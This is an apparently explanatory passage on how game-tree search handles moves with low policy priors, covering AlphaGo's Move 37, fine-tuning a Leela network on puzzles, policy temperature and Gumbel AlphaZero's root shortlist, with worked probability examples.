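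In that failure, a search without a prior clearly exploited its evaluator. But the old prior would not have prevented this, since it pointed to the same wall. A rule fixed the failure by forcing the search to move on to squares where the value network's mistake became apparent. The result may not carry over to large games such as chess or Go, where a low prior can leave a move unexamined. These agents had only four actions, and their search tried each one once at every position before choosing among them.

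### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, in 2016, is the best-known case of a search choosing a move to which its policy gave a low prior. Google reported that, based on its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. A quotation published by Google Arts & Culture attributes the figure to AlphaGo's calculations.

The figure is an estimate of what people would play, and neither source describes it as the policy prior that the search used in that game. The two are probably close, because the published version of AlphaGo took its prior from a network trained to predict human moves.

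If the prior really was 0.0001, the search had to be long before it would try the move. Under PUCT with a constant c, it takes about 10,000 visits to reach such a move even if its value starts level with the leading move's, and far more if it starts lower. After that, the move's value estimates must have been high enough for it to receive most of the visits. Those estimates came from AlphaGo's simulated games as well as its value network. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that AlphaGo's training involved several sources of randomness, so a second copy trained in the same way might have played something else.

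Move 37 shows that a long search can choose a move with a very low prior. We can't tell from it how often a low prior makes the search miss a good move, because nobody has a list of the good moves AlphaGo missed. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which Google also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. If AlphaGo's prior for that move was equally low, the search would have spent little effort on it.

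### Ways to give unlikely moves more attention

One approach is to improve the policy itself. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a strong Leela network further through self-play without search. They kept it close to the original policy with a KL penalty whose arguments were in the same order as in PUCT's objective, so the penalty was large if the network abandoned a move to which the original policy gave high probability. Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on checkmates in four moves from 77% to 81%, with no loss of playing strength.

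The gains came from near misses. The original network had ranked the solution second in 71% of its failures, and the extra training recovered no solution to which the original network had given a prior probability below about 5%. Search needs the most help with these low-prior moves, because it finds near misses quickly even without the extra training.

Miłosz and colleagues also trained a network on puzzles alone. It improved more on puzzles than any other version they tried, but lost roughly 260 Elo in games without search. This is the best available reason to doubt that recovering forgotten puzzles makes a program stronger. A policy that favors sacrifices everywhere will find some that work, but it will presumably also give high probabilities to many that fail.

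Flattening the prior makes search more likely to try moves with low priors. Leela's policy temperature was 1.45 in the training search that Sandmann and colleagues reproduced and is about 1.36 in matches. Suppose the leading move has a prior of 50% and another has 0.01%, a ratio of 5,000 to 1. A temperature of 1.36 reduces the ratio to about 530 to 1, and 1.45 reduces it to about 360 to 1. For a near miss with a prior of 16%, a temperature of 1.36 only reduces the ratio from 3.1 to 2.3. Flattening therefore gives the largest relative boost to the least likely moves, which are mostly bad.

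Leela's training search also treats unvisited moves at the root as certain wins, the opposite of AlphaZero's rule, so every legal move gets at least one evaluation, whatever its prior. This may partly explain why the training search found 99.4% of the forgotten solutions while the match engine found 97.8% with 800 visits. The two searches also differ in their noise, temperature, exploration constant and stopping rule, so the gap does not isolate the effect of treating unvisited moves as wins.

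Gumbel AlphaZero replaces PUCT at the root with a random shortlist. It adds noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's prior and keeps the moves with the highest totals, which amounts to drawing moves without replacement in proportion to their priors. The search divides its budget equally among the shortlisted moves, drops the worse half, and repeats until one move is left. The ranking combines the noise, the prior and the estimated value, so the prior still counts, but every shortlisted move gets visits in the first round.

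Suppose a chess position has one move with a prior of 96.6% and 34 others with 0.1% each, and the shortlist has 16 places. The high-prior move almost always takes one place, and the other 34 are equally likely to fill the remaining 15, so each has about a 44% chance of being searched. With a budget of 800, each shortlisted move gets about 12 visits in the first round, whereas PUCT would normally not visit a move with a 0.1% prior at all with that budget. In a Go position with 249 moves at 0.1%, the chance falls to about 6%.

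A blunder that the value network overrates has the same 44% chance of making the shortlist as a winning sacrifice with the same prior. Twelve visits may be enough to expose the blunder if its refutation is obvious, but the search still relies on its priors below the root to find that refutation. If a program turns off the noise for matches, the shortlist contains only the 16 moves with the highest priors, and the search never examines the rest, however long it runs.
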